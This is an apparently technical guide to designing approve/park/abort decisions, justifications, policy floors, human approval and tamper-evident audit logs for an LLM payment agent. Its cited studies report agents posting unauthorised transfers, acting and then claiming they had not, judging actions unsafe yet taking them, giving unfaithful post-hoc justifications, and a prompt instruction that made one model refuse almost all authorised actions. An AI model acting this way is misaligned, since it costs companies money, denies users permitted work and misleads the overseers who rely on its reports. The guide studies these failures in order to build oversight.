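A decision can depend strongly on a justification written before it, which may make it seem that the justification must be the real reason for the decision. In Devasier's results, LLaDA chose the right verdict 57.3% of the time when given the faulty justifications it had written for wrong verdicts, and 97.1% of the time when given justifications written by people.

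But the input affects the decision by two routes, directly and through the text. Take the agent that has learned to park every payment to a foreign bank. Seeing the foreign account may make it more likely to write something cautious, and the most natural caution for this file is that nobody has confirmed the new account. That sentence then makes "park" more likely. Deleting it might even change the decision to "approve", so the sentence did help produce the decision. But it omits the foreign bank, which is what prompted the model's caution. An auditor who relied on the sentence would still make the same wrong prediction about the domestic supplier.

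A model may also reach its decision before it writes the justification. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* predicted models' final answers from their internal activity before they had written any reasoning.

The order of the fields also affects which reasons are recorded. In the housing study, when the explanation came before the choice, Qwen's explanations mentioned distance 32 percentage points more often and Phi-4's 34 points more often. Cai and colleagues warn that such counts describe the text and do not measure internal reasoning. A finance department that counts how many justifications mention changed bank details could see the number jump after reordering the schema's fields, even if the payments were no different.

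### Provider rules on field order

A developer who wants the justification first has to make sure that the provider keeps it there. Anthropic keeps the fields in the order of the schema, with one exception: required fields come first and optional fields follow. Suppose a developer decides that routine approvals need no justification and makes that field optional:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
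    "evidence": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
    "justification": { "type": "string" },
    "decision": { "type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "park", "abort"] },
    "resume_condition": { "type": "string" }
  },
  "required": ["evidence", "decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema lists the justification before the decision, but Claude will write the evidence first, then the decision, then the justification, if it writes one at all. This causes no error, because the output is valid and the software finds every field by name. The problem may not be visible in the stored record either, because a database can reorder the fields of a JSON object.

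Anthropic's remedy is to mark every field as required, which keeps the justification in its place even if the developer allows it to be null instead of text. OpenAI keeps the schema's order too, but it accepts only required fields and suggests null for values that may be missing. Because the schema then allows null, ordinary code has to reject a parked payment whose justification is null.

The forum post *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?* quotes older Google documentation saying that the Gemini API put fields in alphabetical order by default. In another post, *Output order in structured outputs*, a developer wanted a "reasoning" field before "primary_categories" but got the reverse until they renamed the field "explanation". In the payment schema, "decision" comes first in the alphabet, so with that default the agent would have decided before writing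 anything else. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced that Gemini 2.5 and later models keep the order of the schema.

Google's example in that announcement has a subtler version of the problem. The example is a spam filter that answers in one of two shapes. The shape for spam begins with a "reason" field, followed by the type of spam, and the shape for acceptable messages begins with a "summary" field. The reason correctly comes before the type, but the model has already classified the message as spam once it writes the field name "reason". A payment schema with separate shapes for approved and parked payments would commit the agent in the same way, at the first field name that differs between them. A single shape with one decision field avoids this.

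### What to ask for

A single sentence of free text is the most common justification, but a schema can ask for more specific things.

| Content | Entry for the parked payment | Software can check | Software cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | nobody has confirmed the new account by phone | that the field contains text | whether the sentence explains the decision |
| Reason code | BANK_DETAILS_UNCONFIRMED | that the code is on the list and is allowed with "park" | whether another reason mattered more |
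| Evidence pointer | supplier record, entry for the change | that the entry exists and has the stated date | whether the entry affected the decision |
| Rule applied | payment policy, rule on changed bank details | that the rule exists and covers the recorded facts | whether the model used the rule |
| Strongest reason against | the invoice matches the order and the delivery note | that the documents do match | whether a stronger reason exists |
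| What would change the decision | confirmation by phone on the old number | whether the call took place, and what the agent decides afterwards | whether some other change would also have been enough |

*Reason codes* are fixed labels for common reasons. They make decisions easy to count, so a finance manager can see how many payments are waiting for a phone call. As with any list under constrained decoding, a model whose reason is missing has to choose another. No sensible company would include a code for "foreign bank, no other reason", so an agent that decided on that basis would always record a more acceptable reason. An "other" code with a text field helps if the model would state the missing reason there, but not if it would leave that reason out of the text too.

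Some record formats don't use free text. *Template: Decision Log Schema*, a published form for logging the decisions of agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, requires the sources used, the policies invoked and a confidence level of high, medium or low. Codes for the cause of any uncertainty are optional. The form's example, a medium-confidence answer that needs human review, omits these codes, so the reviewer doesn't learn what the agent was unsure about.

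*Evidence pointers* give software the most to check, provided that they name a record and not just a topic. Code can compare "Supplier record, bank details changed 2 days ago" with the database, for example, but the company has to write that code itself. Anthropic's citation feature links Claude's statements to passages in documents, but it does not work with JSON output, so the model has to write the pointers as ordinary fields. Anthropic's schemas can require a minimum of one pointer but no higher minimum, while OpenAI's can require more.

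*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) shows why this extra code is worth writing. It tested four models on taking orders, both with a prompt alone and with an enforced JSON schema. The schema changed the share of orders with the right meaning by at most 4.3 percentage points, and the best model still got only 81.3% right. The paper therefore recommends using a *domain verifier*, ordinary code that checks the output against business facts, and storing its verdict beside the model's output. For the payment, a verifier could check when the bank details changed and whether the file records a call. If the agent cites the rule on changed bank details for a supplier whose details have not changed in years, the verifier can reject the justification without any information about the model.

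A field for the strongest reason against the decision is most useful when the agent is likely to approve. Having to fill it in may lead the agent to mention the changed bank details, which it could otherwise pass over. If the field comes before the decision, it can prevent a bad approval, but it can also prevent a good one. If it comes afterwards, it can only warn a human reader. None of the experiments above tested such a field, so a company would have to try both positions on its own past cases.

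#### Resume conditions

A resume condition such as "Finance confirms the new account by phone" can be read as an instruction to staff or as a prediction that the agent will approve once the call has taken place. The instruction is correct if the policy requires the call. The prediction can still be wrong, because an agent with the foreign-bank habit would look at the case again after the confirmation and park it a second time.

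A *counterfactual self-explanation* is a model's statement of what would have changed its answer. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), these statements are valuable because anyone can check them by making the stated change and seeing whether the model's answer changes. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found that models are poor at writing them. When asked to alter an input so that they would have answered differently, the models usually succeeded, but made far bigger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they usually made one too small to alter their answer.

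For a parked payment, the first kind of error would be to demand a phone call, a new contract and a director's signature when the call alone would do. The second would be to set a condition that leaves the payment on hold even after finance meets it. It is safer to take the resume condition from the payment policy and use the model's version only when the policy doesn't state one.

### Boilerplate

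Asking for more fields does not guarantee more information. The following output fits the schema:

```json
{
  "evidence": ["payment policy"],
  "justification": "The request was reviewed and requires further verification.",
  "decision": "park",
  "resume_condition": "Verification is completed."
}
```

Every field is filled in and nothing in the record is false, but the same text would fit almost any parked payment. The finance team would not know whom to call, and the company could say little about the delay if the law required an explanation. Extra fields can be filled just as uninformatively, with "other" as the code or "none identified" as the strongest reason against.

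Evaluators of model judges have faced the same habit. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives a second model the question, both answers and the judge's rationale, and asks whether the rationale identifies a real difference between the answers. A rationale passes if it names a specific error in the rejected answer or a specific strength that the rejected answer lacks. It fails if it says only that one answer is better or more complete, or mentions only surface features such as formatting.

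Under a similar test for payments, a justification would pass if it named a fact in the file that separates this payment from one the agent should approve. "The bank details changed two days ago and the file has no phone confirmation" passes, while "requires further verification" fails. An easier check is to attach each justification to a few other parked payments and see whether it still fits. Several justifications can properly give the same reason, for example if twenty suppliers change banks in a month, but each should then point to a different supplier record, which software can check.

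A test for boilerplate measures only how specific a justification is, so the agent with the foreign-bank habit would pass it easily.

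## What approve, park and abort do, and who has the last word

When the agent writes "park", other software has to carry out the decision. Developers often describe that software's behaviour as a *state machine*, which is a list of the states a case can be in and the events that move it from one to another. For the payment, it could look like this:

| State | Event | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
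| New | decision is approve | permits this one payment |
| New | decision is park | saves the case and notifies finance |
| New | decision is abort | closes the case |
| Parked | finance records the phone confirmation | evaluates the payment again |
| Parked | a relevant record or rule changes | evaluates the payment again |
| Parked | finance rejects the payment | closes the case |
| Parked | the deadline passes | closes the case or sends it to a second reviewer |
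| Permitted | the permission expires before the payment goes out | evaluates the payment again |
| Closed | somebody still wants to pay | requires a new request |

Parking makes sense only if the same request could become payable later. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a benchmark of company project reviews, distinguishes SUSPENSION, which means waiting for a missing prerequisite, from REWORK, which means the submission itself has to change. A payment that still needs a phone call is a suspension. If the invoice has the wrong amount, a phone call won't correct it, so the payment system should abort the request and wait for a new invoice.

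*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes three gaps that should make an agent pause. A *specification gap* is a missing input, such as an account number, and the agent should ask for it. A *verification gap* is a fact the agent cannot confirm. The agent should make one limited check and, if that fails, hand the case to a person. An *authority gap* is a binding or high-impact action that nobody has explicitly approved. The changed bank details are a verification gap, and the agent cannot phone the supplier, so the case goes to finance. All three gaps depend on what the operation requires, so the pause doesn't rely on the model's uncertainty.

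### How a parked payment moves on

To settle the case later, the software has to save the exact payment, the decision and its justification, the resume condition, the deadline and the role allowed to act on the case. It has to keep these in storage that survives a crash.

Faramesh, the system designed by Fatmi, shows what can happen next. It reduces each proposed action to a fixed set of fields, such as the actor, the operation and the amount, and discards the agent's written justification. It then computes a *hash* of those fields, a short fingerprint that changes if any of them changes. Fixed rules decide the case from three inputs,

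decision = Eval(A, P, S),

where A is the action, P the policy and S the current state of the system, including any human approvals. The result is PERMIT, DEFER or DENY, and the same inputs always give the same result. Since the justification is not an input, a persuasive one cannot help a payment through.

In this design, a person's approval of a deferred action changes S. The software then checks the action against the rules again, and that second evaluation decides whether the action goes ahead. Suppose finance supplies the missing fact by confirming the supplier's new account on Wednesday. If nothing else has changed, the second evaluation permits the payment. The rules can still stop it if the bank details changed again on Tuesday or a colleague has already paid the invoice. If somebody has edited the account number in the request, the hash no longer matches and the approval does not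 apply.

The second evaluation does not involve the agent, which might give a different answer the second time.

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) shows what can go wrong without this step. The paper tested Agno, a framework for running agents, on bank transfers that waited for a person's approval. In one test, the person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, and another payment then used up the money. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four cases with each of three models. In a second test, the person withdrew one transfer and approved another. Agno made the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message, again in all four cases with each model.

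Fatmi does not specify who may approve. In the payment example, finance approves, and the software should reject approvals from the agent or from whoever requested the change of bank details. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that an approval request name the specific action and its key details, here the amount and the new account.

Under Fatmi's rule, an action does not go ahead if the system fails or times out before reaching a decision. In 200 tests with timeouts or an emergency stop, the prototype denied or deferred every action. Permissions can also expire, and an operator can revoke one until the action has taken place. Each permission can be limited to a single use, so that software retrying a payment after a crash does not pay twice. When Fatmi sent the prototype a million copies of one request, it never executed the action twice.

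### What an abort leaves half done

In Fatmi's model, a denied action leaves the system as it was. That holds for a single action, but an agent may already have taken several by the time it aborts a task. Suppose the payment agent could edit supplier records. It might replace the old account with the new one, schedule the payment and e-mail the supplier the payment date before noticing that nobody had made the phone call. Aborting would stop the 8,400-euro payment, but the new account would still be in the record, and the next invoice could be paid to it.

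*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in simulated environments. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 posted unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. Three models tried to send $5,000,000, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money.

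In 2.6% of the runs in which an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed it hadn't. In a payment system, the decision record would then contain "abort" while the action log contained a completed transfer. The payment agent in the running example can't cause this mismatch, because it only returns a decision and other software runs the payment tool.

For agents with more tools, developers can put every check before the first step that is hard to reverse. They can also define how to undo each earlier step, so that an abort restores the old account, removes the scheduled date and sends the supplier a correction.

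### When parking pays

Parking costs staff time and delays the supplier, so a company needs to know when it is worth it. Let p be the probability that the payment is legitimate. Suppose a wrong approval costs the full 8,400 euros, a wrong abort costs 400 in late fees and repeated work, and parking costs 80 whatever the outcome. Assume for now that the reviewer always gets it right. The expected costs are

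approve: 8,400 × (1 − p)

abort: 400 × p

park: 80.

Approving is cheaper than parking when 8,400 × (1 − p) is less than 80, which happens when p is above about 0.99. Aborting is cheaper than parking when 400 × p is less than 80, which happens when p is below 0.20. Between those two values, the company should park.

If the company couldn't park, it would approve when p is above 0.955 and abort when p is below it. At p = 0.955, either choice has an expected cost of about 382 euros, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile.

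The method comes from research on classifiers with a *reject option*, which may decline to classify a doubtful case. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Geifman and El-Yaniv for the closely related idea of *selective prediction*. A predictor that declines its least certain cases answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that this work dealt with single answers. An agent several steps into a task also has to consider unresolved doubts from earlier steps and actions it can no longer reverse.

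The upper threshold depends on the amount. It is 0.84 for a payment of 500 euros and 0.999 for one of 84,000 euros. A single threshold for all invoices would be too strict for small ones or too loose for large ones.

#### Poor estimates

These thresholds are useful only if p is accurate, and the approval threshold leaves very little room for error. Suppose an agent gives p = 0.995 for a thousand payments of 8,400 euros and approves them all. If the estimate is right, five are fraudulent and the company loses 42,000 euros. If the true figure is 0.97, thirty are fraudulent and it loses 252,000 euros. Parking all the payments would have cost 80,000 euros.

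Noticing such an error takes a lot of data. Among a hundred past payments, the difference between 0.99 and 0.97 is one fraud or three, which could easily be chance. Under these costs, an agent that always reports 70 to 80 percent confidence, as Ramp's engineers found models tend to, would park every payment, so its estimates would be useless but not dangerous.

#### Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculation also assumed a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer releases a share m of the fraudulent payments, the expected cost of parking rises to 80 + 8,400 × m × (1 − p), which changes the thresholds.

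| Fraudulent payments the reviewer releases | Abort below | Park between | Approve above |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.74 and 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 and 0.981 | 0.981 |

The approval threshold barely changes, but the abort threshold rises steeply. When a payment is probably fraudulent, even a small chance that the reviewer lets it through costs more than a wrong abort. A company whose reviewers approve by habit should therefore abort many cases that it would otherwise park.

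The 80 euros may be too low as well. Canale points out that automating most cases can increase the total work, because people have to handle the exceptions, check the output and maintain the system. Suppose a clerk used to spend six minutes on every payment and now spends thirty on each parked one, because the agent parks the difficult cases and the clerk has to reconstruct them. If the agent parks more than one payment in five, the clerk spends more time than before.

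### How well agents choose

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents refrain from acting when they should. Their benchmark, AgentAbstain, has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are nearly identical, but one has a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data that means the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

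The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of tasks correctly when they should have acted and 59.1% when they should have held back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting. The models did best when a tool they needed was missing and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, where they got 28% of pairs right.

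Two findings are worrying for payments. Models were no better at holding back on tasks that would change something than on tasks that only asked for information. In tasks where the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned it to the agent, so more information would not have prevented those failures. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

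A fixed list of decisions removes one of the failures in this benchmark. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took no action but did not say it was holding back, so the user learned nothing. A payment agent with a required decision field cannot stop silently if the software treats a missing answer as an error.

#### Training a model to defer

A developer can also train a model to answer "not enough evidence". Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, did this with a small text classifier that outputs YES, NO or TBD. Its training data included examples labelled TBD, so it could learn to recognise undecidable cases. The company using the model can still set a minimum probability for each answer and treat anything below it as TBD.

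The classifier was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. It did worst on TBD, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for YES and 0.85 for NO.

Chandrasekaran also measured how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, and found an average gap of 3.4 percentage points. The approval threshold for the 8,400-euro payment is above 99%, so an average-sized error would be enough to turn a park into an approval. The average does not show how large the gap is among the most confident answers, which are the only ones that can lead to approval here.

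#### Saying that an action is unsafe, and doing it anyway

In *SAMEFACT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers about whether an action is safe can be a poor guide to what the model does. This matters to a company that tests its agent by asking whether certain payments are safe. They wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in one safety-relevant fact, such as whether a policy permits or prohibits uploading a file. They gave each situation to six models in three ways, asking them to judge whether the action was safe, to choose between taking it and stopping, or to continue with any action.

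The table shows how much the fact changed the models' responses, in percentage points. A model that always blocked the unsafe version and never the safe one would score 100, and a model that ignored the fact would score 0.

| Model | Judging safety | Act or stop | Free choice of next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| Mistral | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
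| Gemma | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |
| GLM | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |

For every model, the fact mattered most in the safety judgement and least in the free choice. GLM judged 59.4% of the unsafe actions to be unsafe, but took 98.3% of them when it could choose freely.

Choosing between approve, park and abort is closest to the condition in the middle column. That is a reason to make the payment a separate decision rather than let the agent call the payment tool when it sees fit. In a follow-up experiment, presenting the choice as a checkpoint made all six models more sensitive to the fact, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. The size of the effect for payments is unknown, because the situations involved code repositories, data and access rights, and Chen and colleagues recorded only the first response. Still, a company should test its agent with the same prompt and schema it will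 use in production.

### Whether an approved payment goes out

Deng and colleagues used simulated customer requests in an online shop to test whether software carries out a decision. They gave recent models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic 100 cases each, and ran every case once with the person approving an action and once with the person rejecting it.

No model carried out a rejected action, and the models completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In one of the seven failures, the person had approved two cancellations, but the agent made one and then asked again about the other. Another agent asked for confirmation because the price had changed, which may have been right. These results are far better than the AgentAbstain scores, but the task was easier because a person told the agent what was allowed. In AgentAbstain, the agent had to notice the problem itself.

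The software around the models caused bigger losses. CrewAI, another agent framework, recorded 672 approvals but failed to resume 336 of the approved actions after a pause. This happened when the waiting step was part of a parallel or branching process. The saved data was intact, but the scheduler no longer treated the step as unfinished. After a repair to the scheduling code, all 672 actions went through. The tests reused 42 original requests many times, so the 50% loss shows that the fault is reproducible, but it doesn't show how often companies would encounter it. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a person approved two parallel actions in one combined reply, only one ran. Sending the two approvals separately avoided the problem.

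Deng and colleagues also examined public workflows built with the automation tool n8n. Of the 59 they could compare, four carried out the protected action after a person clicked Reject. Three never checked which button the person had clicked. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path wrote "Approved" into the status field.

These faults could stop the 8,400-euro payment after finance confirms the account, or let it go out after finance rejects the account. A company can look for both problems by running the same test payment through the whole system twice, approving it once and rejecting it once, and checking the bank's records each time.

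### The policy floor

The payment policy requires a phone call after every change of bank details, even when the agent is 99.5% sure the payment is legitimate. A *policy floor* enforces rules like this outside the model. The model proposes a decision, ordinary code works out the least cautious decision that the rules allow, and the software uses whichever is more cautious.

Pacella and colleagues describe this as a formula. If π(e) is the model's proposal for case e and r(e) is the floor, the final decision is

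g(e) = max(π(e), r(e)),

where "max" picks the more cautious of the two. If the model's output is invalid, a fixed rule that respects the floor decides the case. If several rules apply, the strictest sets the floor.

For the payment, the code would set the floor to "park" if the bank details had changed and the file held no phone confirmation from after the change. The software would then park the payment if the agent proposed "approve", but would let an "abort" stand, because the floor only makes decisions more cautious.

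In this last case, the payment example differs from the study. Pacella and colleagues used three levels of scrutiny for new employees: standard, enhanced and human approval. Human approval was the most cautious, so a floor at that level ensured that a person saw the case. In the payment system, abort ranks above park. A floor of "park" stops money from leaving without a person's involvement, but the agent can still abort a legitimate payment that nobody in finance has seen. A company that wants a person to see every such case has to prevent the agent from either approving or aborting the payment until somebody has reviewed it.

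#### What the onboarding study found

Without a floor, Qwen2.5 proposed "enhanced", one level too low, for all 43 profiles that required human approval. Its accuracy on the full set of 166 was still 74%, because it got the other 123 right. A company that looked only at accuracy could have missed that the model failed every case requiring human approval.

The other model, llama3.1, made the opposite mistake. It sent 10 cases to a person that did not need to go, along with all 43 that did. Two of the 43 went only because the model's output was invalid and the fixed rule took over.

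| System | Required cases sent to a person | Other cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| Qwen2.5 with floor | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |
| llama3.1 alone | 43 of 43 | 10 of 123 |
| llama3.1 with floor | 43 of 43 | 8 of 123 |
| fixed rules, no model | 43 of 43 | 0 of 123 |

*Recall*, the share of required cases that reached a person, was 1.0 for both models with the floor in place. The floor came from the same policy that defined the correct answers, so it could miss a case only if the code was faulty. Pacella and colleagues acknowledge this and present the perfect score as confirmation that the mechanism works, not as evidence of accuracy.

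Without the floor, Qwen2.5 chose less scrutiny than the company wanted. The prompt did not contain the company's policy, so the model was relying on its general judgement of risk, not disobeying a rule. The experiment shows that this judgement is no substitute for a company's rules, but it cannot show how often a model breaks a rule that is in its prompt.

In one run with Qwen2.5, the floor raised the model's proposal in 143 of the 166 cases and left it unchanged in the other 23. It raised 43 proposals to human approval and 100 from "standard" to "enhanced".

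Fixed rules alone got everything right in the last row of the table, which raises the question of why a model is needed. Pacella and colleagues accept this objection for the decision they tested, but argue that a model is useful where the policy leaves room for judgement. Canale's benchmark supports the same division of labour. Ordinary code with the supplied rules and structured facts passed all 1,700 reviews, while three language models passed 95%, 83% and 74%. Over a whole project, which needs several reviews in a row, the models' success rates fell to 77%, 42% and 25%. Code should check whether somebody has made a phone call, while a model is more useful for judging whether the e-mail requesting the change looks suspicious.

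#### Why not put the rule in the prompt?

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared instructions in a prompt with checks in software. They gave seven models 120 scenarios in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had clearly authorised the action. When the prompt told the models to pause where necessary, they stopped 63% to 83% of the hazardous actions, but some also refused almost all the authorised actions. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised actions without the instruction and only one with it. GPT-5.4-mini completed 17 without it and 19 with it.

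When software checked each tool call instead, it stopped 88% to 91% of the hazardous actions, and the models completed 18 to 22 of the 24 authorised ones. Some of the remaining hazardous cases were also safe, because the agent refused on its own and never reached the check. With so few authorised scenarios, small differences between models mean little, but GPT-4o's drop from 19 to one is too large to be chance.

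#### Where the guarantee ends

Pacella and colleagues guarantee only that the decision will not fall below the floor if the input data and the policy are correct. The guarantee does not cover corrupted records, mistakes in the policy, errors in extracting facts from documents, malicious instructions hidden in free text, or misuse of tools after the decision. For example, a fraudster who got a false phone confirmation into the supplier file would lower the floor to "approve", even though the software applied the rule correctly.

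The floor also doesn't prevent unnecessary caution. With llama3.1, eight people's files still went to a reviewer for no reason, and a more cautious model could send far more.

The test was small. It covered one company's onboarding process, using synthetic profiles that the company supplied and judged realistic, and two compressed models of about eight billion parameters each. Pacella and colleagues describe the method's use in other processes as a hypothesis. The formula would work the same way in a payment system, but the test doesn't show how often the models there would need correcting.

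### A check that eventually gives way

Some rules are hard to turn into code because they depend on what was said in a conversation, such as whether the customer really asked for a refund. *Think Before You Act: Decision Gate for LLM Agents* (2026), an October paper separate from the one by Bandara and colleagues, presents a softer check for these rules, called JevAct. Before an agent changes a record, code checks the facts in the tool records, and a decision model similar to JEV answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If the check finds a problem, JevAct discards the proposed action and gives the agent the reason so it can try again.

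It allows two such revisions, then carries out the agent's next proposal without checking it. The designers chose this so that a mistaken check could not block the agent forever, but it gives the agent the last word. In the payment example, the agent could propose the transfer three times and succeed on the third, even though the code had found no phone confirmation. The feedback after the second attempt includes an instruction to reply to the user instead, but the agent can ignore it.

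The threshold is lenient too. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If the decision model gave a 10% probability that the user had authorised the payment, JevAct would count that as a yes.

JevAct helped most in simulated telephone support, where the main failure was giving up too early. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by 16.9 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On airline bookings, where the check was meant to stop changes that broke the rules, four of six agents improved on the same measure and two got worse. In a third benchmark, which tests tool calls without a written policy, all nine agents improved, by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

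The airline result is the most relevant to payments because the main danger in both cases is that the agent makes a forbidden change, not that it hands over too soon. The result only weakly supports using JevAct to protect the 8,400 euros. A company could still use JevAct for questions that code cannot answer, as long as a policy floor applies to the final proposal and the software parks the payment when the agent runs out of revisions.

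## Writing and keeping the decision record

Suppose the agent parks the 8,400-euro payment on Monday, finance confirms the new account by phone on Wednesday morning, and the software releases the money that afternoon. Six months later, the supplier claims a late fee, or the company learns that the new account belonged to a fraudster, and somebody has to work out what happened. Asking the agent would be little help, because its model would write a new explanation from whatever the question contained. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that this explanation is worth very little in a dispute. The other side will want to know who authorised the transaction, within what limits, and what happened next.

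The agent's JSON output omits almost all of this information, including the documents the agent read, the version of the policy, the phone call and the transfer.

### What the record has to hold

| Entry | For this payment | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as seen | the full text sent to the model on Monday, and its hash | software |
| Versions | model, prompt, schema and tools in use | software |
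| Policy version | payment policy in force on Monday | software |
| Authority | the agent's identity and its payment limit | software |
| Proposed decision | park | model |
| Evidence, justification, resume condition | the three text fields | model |
| Floor and final decision | floor: park; final decision: park | software |
| Override | none | software, with a reason from the person |
| Human response | new account confirmed, with time and role | finance, through the software |
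| Second evaluation | payment permitted on Wednesday | software |
| Outcome | the bank's reference and the time of the transfer | payment software |

The software has to save the inputs at the moment it sends them. By Wednesday the supplier's file contains a phone confirmation, so an investigator who opened it later might think the agent had overlooked the confirmation. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends saving a copy just before each call to the model, because that is the only time the prompt, the retrieved documents and the user's message are all in one place. If storage is limited, the company can keep a hash of everything and full copies of the parts that are hardest to reconstruct, such as search results.

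Published formats are less strict about versions than this table. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Its March 2026 version requires records to include the agent software's version but makes the model's name and the hash of the input optional. The *Template* for Copilot Studio agents also requires the agent's version but only recommends recording the version of the rules and a fingerprint of the underlying system. A record could meet either format's minimum requirements without showing which model made the decision.

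Only two rows of the table come from the model. The others can also contain mistakes, but an investigator can check them against the bank's records, the policy archive or the memory of the person who made the call. The model's account of its own reasons cannot be checked this way. Some formats obscure this difference. Sharif's format, for example, has optional fields for a confidence score, a risk score and the number of alternatives the agent considered. With a language model, these will often be the model's own estimates, yet they appear in the same record as timestamps and session numbers. A company can avoid the confusion by labelling each field with who or what wrote it.

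The agent also must not be able to edit the record. Darinor recommends giving the agent's software a credential that can add entries but cannot read, change or delete them, and keeping the log out of reach of the agent's tools. Proposals differ on who should sign the entries. Sharif's optional signature uses the agent's own key, so it shows only that someone holding that key wrote the entry. In AGTP-LOG, a May 2026 IETF draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries instead, so that an agent cannot forge its own history.

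### How a hash chain reveals a change

Access rules limit who can change a record. A *hash chain* helps to detect a change that somebody has made anyway, a property called *tamper evidence*. Each entry gets a hash that depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) followed by the event in canonical form).

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The *canonical form* is a fixed way of writing JSON, so the same content always gives the same bytes. Without it, a database that reordered the fields would change the hash. To add an entry, the software writes the event in canonical form, puts the previous hash in front of it, hashes the result and stores the new hash with the entry. The chain begins with a fixed starting value, h(0).

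Here are three entries for the payment, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| i | Event | h(i−1) | h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: park, new account unconfirmed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Wednesday: finance confirms the account | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Wednesday: approve, 8,400 euros | b94a | 20d7 |

Suppose an employee who wants to hide the delay changes entry 1 from "park" to "approve". A verifier recomputes the entry's hash and gets, say, 51f3, where the record has 7c1e. The employee could replace the stored hash with 51f3, but then the check fails at entry 2, because hashing 51f3 followed by entry 2 does not give b94a. To hide the change, the employee would have to recompute every hash to the end of the chain. Someone with full control of the database can do that, so the company also needs to give a recent hash to an outsider. An outsider who holds 20d7 would notice that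 the chain now ends differently.

If entry 3 disappears, the verifier recomputes 7c1e and b94a and finds both correct. The remaining chain ends with the phone call, exactly as it did on Wednesday before the approval, so the verifier cannot tell that an entry is missing. The company has paid 8,400 euros, but the record no longer contains the approval.

Sharif's format also has a weakness: someone could alter the newest record undetected until the next one arrives, unless the newest record is signed. This is because each record contains the hash of the record before it but no hash of itself.

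A copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would also expose a missing entry, if the copy was made after the entry was written. Shaw's system periodically signs a summary of its newest entries, but in the exported chains up to several hundred entries at a time were not yet covered by a signed summary. Emirdag (2026) proposes in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* that agent operators register their records with an independent custodian, under rules that include a check for gaps in the sequence. In its guidance *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, also calls for records that an outsider can verify without privileged access to the operator's systems.

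### What happens when the database crashes

The newest entry can be lost without any tampering if the database crashes before writing it to disk. Shaw's fault-injection study (November 2026) tested whether a system called Oathpost can prevent this by saving each decision before answering. Oathpost keeps its decisions in a hash chain and returns an error if it cannot save one.

Shaw ran the system 70 times for 75 seconds each, at 30 requests a second. Five runs were normal. In each of the other 65, Shaw caused one of 13 kinds of fault, with five runs for each kind. The faults included killing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network to it, filling its storage, and killing the decision service. A separate program recorded the answer to every request and afterwards compared its record with the chain.

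Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no response. Every returned decision appeared exactly once in its chain, and every chain passed verification.

A result of zero could also mean that the checking program could not detect losses. Shaw therefore repeated the database crash with *asynchronous commit*, a setting under which the database reports an entry as saved before it reaches the disk. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, as the shortened payment chain does.

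The study covers one system on one laptop, and Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it. Shaw did not cut the power, simulate a dishonest administrator or combine faults. No decisions went missing in these tests, but Shaw ran each fault only five times, so rarer losses remain possible.

#### The cost of waiting for the record

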